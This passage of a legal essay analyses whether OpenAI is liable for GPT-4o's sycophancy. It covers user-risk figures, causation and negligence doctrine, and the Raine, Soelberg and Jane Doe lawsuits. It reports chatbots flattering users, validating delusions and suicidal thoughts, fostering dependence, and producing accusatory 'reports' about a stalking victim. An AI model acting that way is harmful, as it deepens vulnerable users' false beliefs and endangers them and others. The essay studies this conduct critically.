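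This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI kept the model because users liked it. But a person can want a friendly chatbot without wanting false praise. Removing the model also had drawbacks. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

OpenAI reduced the risk in other ways. Only paying users could get the restored GPT-4o, and they had to select it. In September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a more careful model regardless of which one the user had picked. GPT-4o therefore seems to have run without that safeguard for some weeks after it was restored.

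In a public question-and-answer session in late October, Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being, and OpenAI did so for another three and a half months. After that session, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that the model was harming some users, though his statement does not show when he reached this view or how serious he thought the harm was.

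OpenAI's retirement announcement said that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people. The announcement did not mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials in internal meetings also cited the company's difficulty in containing the model's potential for harmful outcomes. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said that outside developers could continue to build on the model.

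### How many users were at risk?

The best available figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). The company estimated what share of weekly users showed signs of three problems. It also asked clinicians to compare answers from its updated GPT-5 model with GPT-4o's answers in difficult conversations. The third column below applies the estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

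| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The first two rows count people who seemed to be in crisis while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT had harmed. Any product with 800 million users will have many customers in distress. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms. OpenAI drew the sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so there is no comparable figure for the spring.

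The estimates may also understate how many people were vulnerable, because most people prone to delusional thinking would show no sign of psychosis in a given week. Mental health professionals told the Times that this group, which may make up 5% to 15% of the population, is among those most at risk from constant validation.

Even so, a rare failure could harm many people. If bad answers worsened the condition of just 1% of the people in the first row, that would be 5,600 people. After October 27, OpenAI could not dismiss a problem just because it affected a tiny percentage of users.

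The same document suggests that the company could improve quickly once it tried. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of GPT-5's answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% with the previous version to 92% with the October update. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI ran these tests against its own standards, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But the update came about two months after GPT-5's release, which makes it harder to argue that large improvements were infeasible.

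It is less clear that OpenAI could have moved as fast in the spring. It first had to define the problems and build the tests, and more than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. Some dangers emerge only over many messages, and OpenAI has called recognizing them a "difficult, long-term challenge". Still, the company acknowledged on May 2 that its research on emotional reliance was not part of the launch process, and almost six months passed before it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

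Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to increase use of ChatGPT. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman told the Times that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many people, and a growth target does not by itself show that OpenAI intended to make anyone dependent.

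The company had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, so this does not show that heavy use caused the problems. Either way, a rise in daily use was not good evidence that users were doing well.

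Some OpenAI staff had worried about this for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's technology around the time of the Replika debate and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was speaking in hindsight, but employees did argue about emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack at the time. The Decoder also reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, though that may only have been a clumsy description of the market.

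### A corrected mistake or a tolerated habit?

Judged on HH alone, OpenAI appears to have made a mistake and corrected it. Its own guidelines opposed flattery. Staff recognized the problem within three days of starting the rollout and finished the withdrawal about two days later. The company then explained the error in some detail and promised that bad behavior could block future launches even when user trials looked good. Its main failing was launching despite the testers' doubts, which it admitted.

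GPT-4o's history as a whole looks more like tolerated behavior. OpenAI knew that GG was too agreeable but kept it as the default for months. It later brought GPT-4o back for people who preferred it, and left it available after Altman had acknowledged that it harmed some users. The claim that OpenAI tolerated the agreeableness because users liked it is better supported for August than for April, when the company reportedly kept GG for its technical ability.

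Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI made the decisive choices on purpose, before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that shortly before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". They say it did this to protect engagement. Alice Carrier's mother, represented by Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman cut months of safety testing for the launch to one week. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature.

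If the Raines quote the instruction accurately, it shows what OpenAI told the model to do, but not why. A company might tell its chatbot to keep talking to a suicidal person to hold their attention, or because it thinks a flat refusal would leave them alone in a crisis.

Internal records could settle much of this. The most useful would be the Slack channel's messages, their dates, and a list of who read them before the launch. If the people who approved HH knew that colleagues had identified sycophancy, OpenAI's account of a vague unease would be hard to sustain. The analysis of the user trial also matters. It would be damaging if someone had written that people were returning because the model validated them, and less so if the team had attributed the increase to better answers.

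The key evidence for the months after April would be sycophancy tests of GG and the versions before it. If GG was barely worse than the GPT-4o of 2024, keeping it was a smaller lapse than Altman's remark suggests. Records from August could show whether anyone estimated the harm from bringing GPT-4o back, and whether the company considered waiting until it could redirect sensitive conversations. Plaintiffs may be able to obtain such documents through discovery in California, where OpenAI says a court has coordinated some of the mental health cases in a single proceeding.

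## Can an injury be traced to the behavior?

A company that knowingly leaves a flattering model online is liable to an injured person in negligence or product liability only if its fault, or the product's defect, caused the injury. Causation may be the hardest element to prove in the ChatGPT lawsuits. Injuries to people in crisis often have several plausible causes, and many of the suits concern suicides, which courts long treated as the victim's own doing.

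### What counts as a cause

To apply the but-for test of factual cause to the man on the blood thinner, a court should imagine him having the same conversation with a chatbot whose maker took reasonable care, rather than imagine a world without chatbots. That chatbot would tell him to call his doctor. The flattery caused his stroke if he would probably have called, but not if he had already made up his mind and only wanted approval.

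The injury therefore has to come from the behavior at issue, not from the chatbot in general. Suppose the chatbot had also wrongly told him that the drug would keep protecting him for a month. That error could have caused the stroke even if the flattery made no difference, so he might win a claim based on the error but lose one based on the flattery. The complaints against OpenAI similarly combine different alleged faults.

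In California, where most of the cases are, jurors must decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It must have contributed in more than a trivial way, but it need not be the only cause. The state's standard jury instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which makes the test harder to meet than it sounds. The substantial-factor test gives a different result from asking whether the harm would have occurred anyway mainly when each of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge before reaching a house.

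The claimant must also show legal cause, often called proximate cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. If the man had tripped over his charging cable while reading the praise, the flattery might be a but-for cause of his broken wrist, but falls are not among the harms that make it careless to tolerate a flattering chatbot.

### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

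In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable for the death, because his own act came between it and the collision. Many courts still start from this rule, but they recognize exceptions.

One exception covers a defendant who brought about the victim's state of mind. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, the distress need only be a substantial factor in the suicide. A company that merely tolerated a harmful behavior would face the stricter impulse test, and a victim who planned carefully over several weeks may seem too much in control to have acted on such an impulse.

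Another exception covers those with a duty to prevent suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals and jailers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to church counselors after a 24-year-old they had counseled killed himself. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does. But the church was accused of not referring the man to a professional, whereas the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse, a claim that doesn't require a special duty to rescue.

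A third party's crime can also break the chain of causation, but generally not if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the defendant careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to get there forced another motorist off the road, killing him, and California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne, partly on free speech grounds and partly because Osbourne had no relationship with that particular listener. A chatbot is closer to the radio station in this respect, since it responds to one person's situation while that person is deciding what to do.

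OpenAI has contested this kind of link in another case. A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is strong against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but weaker against a claim that the model gave careless responses to anyone who voiced violent plans, because a firm can foresee that a few users will voice such plans even if it can't identify them in advance.

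### What the studies have measured

The best experimental evidence on sycophancy concerns ordinary advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

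Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, this is good evidence that sycophancy itself changes people's judgment, even after one conversation. It supports the first step in many of the plaintiffs' accounts, in which validation strengthens a belief. But the researchers measured what participants said just after the conversation, mostly about quarrels, and being too sure you are right in a quarrel is very different from psychosis.

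*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers that has more relevant outcomes but a less relevant design. The researchers assigned each of the 981 participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

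Voice seemed to help at first, but its advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. The trial can't establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes among heavy users, because participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes. It also can't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because everyone used ChatGPT and nobody got a deliberately less sycophantic version.

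Clinical reports cover the severe injuries but rarely isolate a cause. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, whose replies validated the idea. She was also taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The transcript makes it plausible that the chatbot shaped what she believed, but it is much harder to say whether she would have become psychotic without it.

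*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients with Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. The search identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions, which shows that clinicians outside the lawsuits see the problem too. The count does not give a rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and so will have missed cases. In some of the 38, the delusions may have driven the chatbot use.

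*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users encounter the behavior, using automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but the examples included emphatic validation of people who thought others were persecuting them. Users rated such conversations higher than average. The researchers could not see what happened to these users afterward, so the study does not show whether the behavior injured them.

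### Why short experiments miss rare injuries

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.01 deaths in a four-week study of 981 people. There could easily be none even if the chatbot had multiplied the risk tenfold. To detect a doubling of the risk reliably, researchers would need to follow roughly 170,000 people in each of two groups for a year. No ethics board would let them assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to be harmful.

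How long a person used the system also matters. Adam Raine's parents describe seven months of use, and the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, describes hundreds of hours. If the danger comes from an attachment that builds over time or a delusion that gets more elaborate with each reply, a single session won't reveal it.

AI companies are better placed than academics to study this. OpenAI already runs A/B tests of new versions, and when it replaced GPT-4o, it changed the model for hundreds of millions of people within days. Comparing signs of crisis in conversations before and after such changes would test the link, though imperfectly. The company would still not see most hospitalizations or deaths.

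### From a group's risk to one person's injury

Suppose somebody did run that study. Epidemiologists would express the result as a relative risk, or RR, which is the risk of injury with the behavior divided by the risk without it. Under some assumptions, the probability that the behavior caused a particular exposed person's injury is:

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would have a psychotic episode in a given year with a careful chatbot, and 15 would with a sycophantic one. The relative risk is 1.5, and 5 of the 15 episodes are extra. Nothing distinguishes those 5 from the other 10, so for each of the 15 people, the chance that the chatbot's sycophancy caused the episode is one in three. Civil plaintiffs must usually show that causation is more likely than not. On this evidence alone, all 15 would lose, even though the behavior caused a third of the episodes.

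| RR | Probability that the behavior caused the injury | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | No |
| 1.5 | 33% | No |
| 2 | 50% | No, exactly even |
| 3 | 67% | Yes |
| 4 | 75% | Yes |

Courts use this threshold. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The rule also errs in plaintiffs' favor. At an RR of 3, every injured user could win, including the one-third who would have been injured anyway.

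A population average can hide a large effect on a few people, as the simulations of targeted manipulation suggest might happen. In a hypothetical population of 10 million users, 2% are susceptible. Without sycophancy, 98 ordinary users and 20 susceptible users would have an episode. Sycophancy does not affect the ordinary users but quadruples the risk for susceptible users, so 80 of them have one. The RR across all users is 178/118, or about 1.5, so every plaintiff would lose on that figure. Among susceptible users the RR is 4, so there is a 75% chance that sycophancy caused any given episode. A plaintiff's case can therefore depend on proving membership in the susceptible group.

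The formula assumes that the study was unbiased and that the plaintiff resembles the people in it. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that it can understate causation, because it may miss cases in which the behavior hastened an injury that would have happened eventually. A suicide at 16 is plainly a harm even if it would otherwise have occurred at 40.

None of the studies described above gives a relative risk for sycophancy and suicide or psychosis, so for now plaintiffs will have to rely on individual evidence, which they have more of than most plaintiffs do. A chat log records each exposure and what the user wrote next, whereas someone who blames a chemical for a cancer can seldom show when the exposure happened or what its immediate effect was. An expert could also give the same messages to a less sycophantic model and compare the replies, but could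 not test how the person would have reacted to the different replies.

### Adam Raine

In their amended complaint, Adam Raine's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by late fall. They say that it validated those thoughts, presented itself as the only one who understood him, and gave him practical information that he used. They also allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm on February 12, 2025, and that his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

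That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a boy who is becoming more ill may use a chatbot more, whatever its rules. If his total chats rose roughly tenfold, the share of messages about self-harm may have been no larger in April than in January.

Another allegation better supports but-for cause. The parents say that Adam wrote of wanting to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the log confirms this, a jury could conclude that a careful reply would have given his family a chance to intervene. ChatGPT's alleged reply is less clearly sycophantic, since it argued against what he proposed. It better fits the claim that the model displaced other people to hold his attention. A jury could also find that the practical information caused the death without deciding whether ChatGPT was sycophantic.

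OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, partly on the grounds that the chatbot referred him to help more than 100 times. Metz, in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*, reports that the company also cites what Adam wrote in the chats. Adam told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored.

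His history of suicidal thoughts is the most serious of these for causation because it raises the chance that he would have died anyway. How much it raises that chance depends on how the behavior affects risk. If the behavior adds a fixed 10 cases per 100,000, the RR is 3 in a group with a baseline of 5, but only 1.2 in a group with a baseline of 50. If it multiplies the risk a person already has, prior illness does not lower the RR and may put him in the group that sycophancy harms most. Nobody has the data to choose between these models. Vulnerability is not a legal defense by itself, because a careless defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable.

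The referrals suggest that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, and a jury may decide that someone who ignored 100 of them would have ignored better ones too. But a referral can do little if the next reply undoes it, and 100 is not many among thousands of chats. The number also implies that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

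OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In California, misuse generally relieves a manufacturer of all liability only if it was unforeseeable, though a jury can reduce an award for a victim's own fault. OpenAI could foresee that a teenager might tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, since it had written rules for that kind of conversation.

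Plaintiffs in a newer case try to rule out prior mental illness. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI has fewer other explanations to offer, though people with no recorded history do sometimes kill themselves. Habib's last conversations also took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so evidence about that model's sycophancy may not apply to his case.

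### The Soelberg suits

Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Greenwich. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in state court in San Francisco that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, on December 29.

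The suits share most of their alleged facts. Over several months with GPT-4o, Soelberg came to believe that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, and the plaintiffs say the chatbot reinforced this belief when it should have challenged it. They blame sycophancy and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which they say let the delusion build from one session to the next. These allegations fit sycophancy more directly than those in the Raine case, because the alleged harm consists of agreement with false beliefs. It is uncertain whether Soelberg would have become dangerous without the chatbot's agreement. The best evidence would be his medical history and the log entries from before the delusions took hold.

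Each estate has a different intervening act to overcome. His must deal with the rule on suicide, and the severity of his alleged psychosis may help because it makes an uncontrollable impulse more believable. Hers must show that violence against others was among the risks that made the model's behavior careless. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg, who has the federal case, noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ for self-harm and harm to others. A record full of warnings about dependence and suicide could therefore help his estate more than hers.

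### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted coordination of 12 California suits, including those brought by the Raines and by Adams's estate. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order delayed their suits by staying all 12 cases until a trial judge was in place. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the complaints.

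In July the proceeding had about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

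In March, OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state case covered the same issues. He refused on April 13. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would fully resolve the federal suit, since one case concerns a killing and the other a suicide. The order let the suit continue but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable or whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

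As of early December 2026, neither proceeding had a reported ruling on the merits. Before any trial, the judges will probably have to decide whether experts may tell a jury that a chatbot's sycophancy can cause psychosis or suicide. In the coordinated proceeding, one such ruling could affect all 33 cases.

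## When is tolerating the behavior negligent?

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's flattery caused an injury will still lose a negligence claim if the company took reasonable care. A company can tolerate a known danger without being careless. Carmakers, for example, sell cheap cars knowing that some people will die in crashes they would have survived in a more expensive car. Whether a company was careless to leave flattery in place depends on to whom it owed a duty of care, what it could foresee and what a fix would have cost.

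### Duty and foreseeability

A judge normally decides whether the company owed the injured person a duty of care, and a jury decides whether the company breached that duty. A company that persuades the judge that it owed no duty can therefore end a case early, sometimes before it has to hand over internal records.

The company's duty to the man on the blood thinner should be easy to establish. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a company whose model answers his questions is acting, rather than merely failing to help him. Duty is much harder to establish if a user attacks someone else, or if the only injury is emotional or financial.

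Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally a court describes the risk. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that courts should describe it generally. A jury would then not have to find the exact course of events foreseeable, as long as the harm came from the general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce.

Lior would describe the risk in general terms whenever an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Experts constantly warn about such failures, and companies sell the technology anyway, so Lior thinks it fair to call the harm foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the specific failure. That seems too general. If "AI may do something its makers did not want" is specific enough, every such injury is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates careless companies from unlucky ones. "The model may endorse users'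 dangerous decisions" is a better description because a company would know from it what to test for.

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot predict harmful AI behavior by common sense, because models often fail in ways that humans do not. The harmful behavior anyone can foresee therefore depends largely on how hard the developer looks for it. Sycophancy only partly fits this argument. Anyone who has managed staff paid on customer ratings could guess that a model trained on ratings would flatter people, but learning how strong the flattery is and which users get it takes testing.

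### Can the company blame the model?

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

The legislature passed this rule as AB 316, mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, identified no defendant who had used the defense successfully. Its only example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay a passenger $812.02. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system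 behaved, even when it was relevant to foreseeability. The final text largely addresses this objection by preserving that evidence.

AB 316 therefore changes less than it might seem to. A company can no longer argue that the model flattered the man of its own accord, but it can use much the same facts about training to argue that nobody could have foreseen the flattery. That argument works for a company that tested well and found nothing, but not for one whose tester had described the problem a week before launch. AB 316 also does not specify whether it applies to earlier injuries, such as the deaths of Adam Raine and Alice Carrier in 2025.

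### Where the carelessness can lie

A company makes several decisions before its AI gives a harmful reply, and any of them could be negligent. What the plaintiff must prove about causation depends on which decision they claim was negligent.

| Decision | Possible carelessness in the invented case | What the man must also prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Staff added users' ratings to the reward signal without checking what users rewarded | A sensible reward would have produced a model that told him to call his doctor |
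| Tests | Nobody tested for flattery | A test would have revealed it in time for a careful company to fix it |
| Release | The manager shipped the model over the tester's warning | The fix would have been ready before his conversation |
| Failure to withdraw | Staff learned of the flattery after launch and left the model online | They had time to act before his conversation |

The choice of reward is probably the hardest decision to challenge as negligent, because training on human ratings is standard practice with real benefits, and an expert would have to reconstruct what a different reward would have produced. Decisions to release a model or not to withdraw it are easier for a jury to judge, because a particular person knew something on a particular date and made a choice. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts also treat a system's safety architecture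 as evidence of how careful its makers were. In a case about flattery, a plaintiff could show the jury which safeguards the company built against malicious users but did not build for vulnerable ones.

### What would care have cost?

In 1947, the federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame when the barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Hand proposed a formula. A defendant who omits a precaution has failed to take reasonable care if

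B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the manager with the flattering chatbot could delay the launch by eight weeks while engineers fixed the problem, at a cost of $50 million. The chatbot has 500 million weekly users, so eight weeks amount to 4 billion user-weeks. Each injury costs $10 million. If the company launches now, it will still finish the fix in eight weeks, so the delay prevents only the injuries that flattery would cause before then.

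| | One extra injury per 50 million user-weeks | One extra injury per billion user-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries the delay would prevent | 80 | 4 |
| Expected loss (P × L) | $800 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the delay (B) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Is launching now negligent? | Yes | No |

The delay is worth its cost if it prevents more than five injuries, or one per 800 million user-weeks. With so many users, a launch can be careless even if almost none of them will ever encounter the danger.

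The manager will not know the true rate. If it must be one of the two in the table, the expected loss exceeds $50 million once the chance that the higher rate is correct passes about 1.3%, so a manager who merely thinks the danger is probably small should still wait. A trial launch would not settle the question, because if a million people used the model for two weeks, we would expect only 0.04 extra injuries even at the higher rate. The company would have to estimate the danger from the model's replies in test conversations, which is another reason to run those tests.

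A company can be negligent for omitting a cheaper precaution even if releasing the model was reasonable. Suppose the lower rate is correct, so the company need not delay the release. Suppose also that spending $1 million on better instructions for the model would halve the injuries, preventing two injuries and $20 million in harm. Failing to improve the instructions would then be negligent.

The calculation must also include the new model's benefits. Suppose its better medical answers would prevent one injury per 40 million user-weeks. Delaying the launch would then prevent 80 injuries but allow 100 others, so the company should launch while looking for a way to reduce the flattery that gives up less of this benefit. OpenAI reportedly kept the version of GPT-4o known as GG for a benefit of this kind, its ability in math, science and coding.

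It is less clear that B should include revenue lost because users return less often once the model stops flattering them. Users who leave because the model has become cold or preachy have lost something, but if they leave because it no longer tells them they are brilliant, much of the lost revenue came from the harmful behavior. If a court counted that revenue in full, flattery would be easier to defend the more profitable it was.

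Judges seldom show jurors the formula and usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Nobody has a figure for extra injuries per user-week for real chatbots, but the formula still helps show which facts matter. For tolerated flattery, the most important facts are probably how many people used the model and how cheap the fix was.

This kind of weighing may also conflict with the First Amendment. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a law professor's commentary on The Volokh Conspiracy, cites a 2002 case in which plaintiffs blamed a murder by a 14-year-old partly on a video game. The federal appeals court thought a test of whether the defendants had taken "efficient precautions" was too vague to apply to protected speech. Courts have rejected similar claims over films, songs and television stunts.

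Those works were the same for everyone, unlike a chatbot's replies. The objection is also stronger against some negligence claims than others. Requiring a company to test for a known problem before launch would limit what its chatbot may say much less than forbidding the chatbot ever to validate a false belief, which would restrict a great deal of harmless conversation. The commentary acknowledges that it is early and that the outcome is hard to predict.

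### Custom and professional standards

A company can be negligent even if it was as careful as its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost barges in a storm off New Jersey. A working radio receiver would have picked up the weather warnings, but receivers were not yet standard on tugs. Hand, who wrote this opinion too, held the owners responsible because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

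Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. Suppose OpenAI showed that most developers had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. A jury could still find that developers should have had one, since researchers had published tests and code in 2023. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a handful of companies make the leading models, and if custom were a full defense, they could protect one another from liability by all failing to take precautions.

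Malpractice law defers more to professional custom. A jury judging a doctor normally considers whether the doctor departed from the field's customary practices, and may not decide that the whole field was careless. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers whether AI developers should get the same deference. Choi reserves it for work that depends on subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. In Choi's view, ordinary software development qualifies, but AI development differs because AI was not yet essential to society and its methods seemed likely to become uniform enough for experts to agree on baseline standards.

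Choi therefore prefers strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts would move to reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline, and to the professional standard where they do not. The claim that society could do without AI already looks weaker than it did in 2024. Testing for sycophancy seems to be something experts can agree on, because outsiders can run the same test on many models. Choosing the mix of training data may remain a matter of judgment for longer.

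The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a full profession. Engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products, and they could lose their livelihoods if they failed to meet mandatory technical and ethical standards. Choi doubts that a professional standard suits a young field without settled practices. Sharma replies that the field's youth and lack of settled practices are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of what happens without one. Reviewers found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and judged none ready for use with patients.

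A customary-care standard without a licensing system would mostly protect companies that tolerated flattery, because rewarding models for users' approval was the custom. With licensing, the tester who warned that the model agreed with everything could refuse to approve the launch before anyone got hurt, and could tell the manager that approving it would be malpractice. But this works only if the profession has a rule about sycophancy and the law requires a licensed engineer's approval. In the invented case, a manager who liked the trial results shipped the model. Until such a system exists, ordinary reasonable care is the better standard for this problem, because it lets a jury find that a common practice was careless.

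### What changes once the company has been told

Keeping a chatbot online in May can be negligent even if launching it was reasonable on what the company knew in April. Reports from users make the danger easier to estimate, and the burden of acting is low because a company that hosts a chatbot can change it for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 update. A carmaker that discovers a defect after the sale must instead find the owners and persuade them to bring their cars in. At the higher rate in the invented case, each further week online adds 10 injuries, or $100 million in harm.

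A firm can also be on notice about a single user. In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026, Doe alleges that GPT-4o worsened the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. She says it endorsed his belief that he had cured sleep apnea, rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports about her, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family and colleagues.

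Doe alleges that OpenAI received several warnings:

- On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. A day later it restored the account and apologized.
- Over the next few days, he sent OpenAI's safety staff a link to a report about Doe. He also told them that he was writing 215 scientific papers, too fast to read them.
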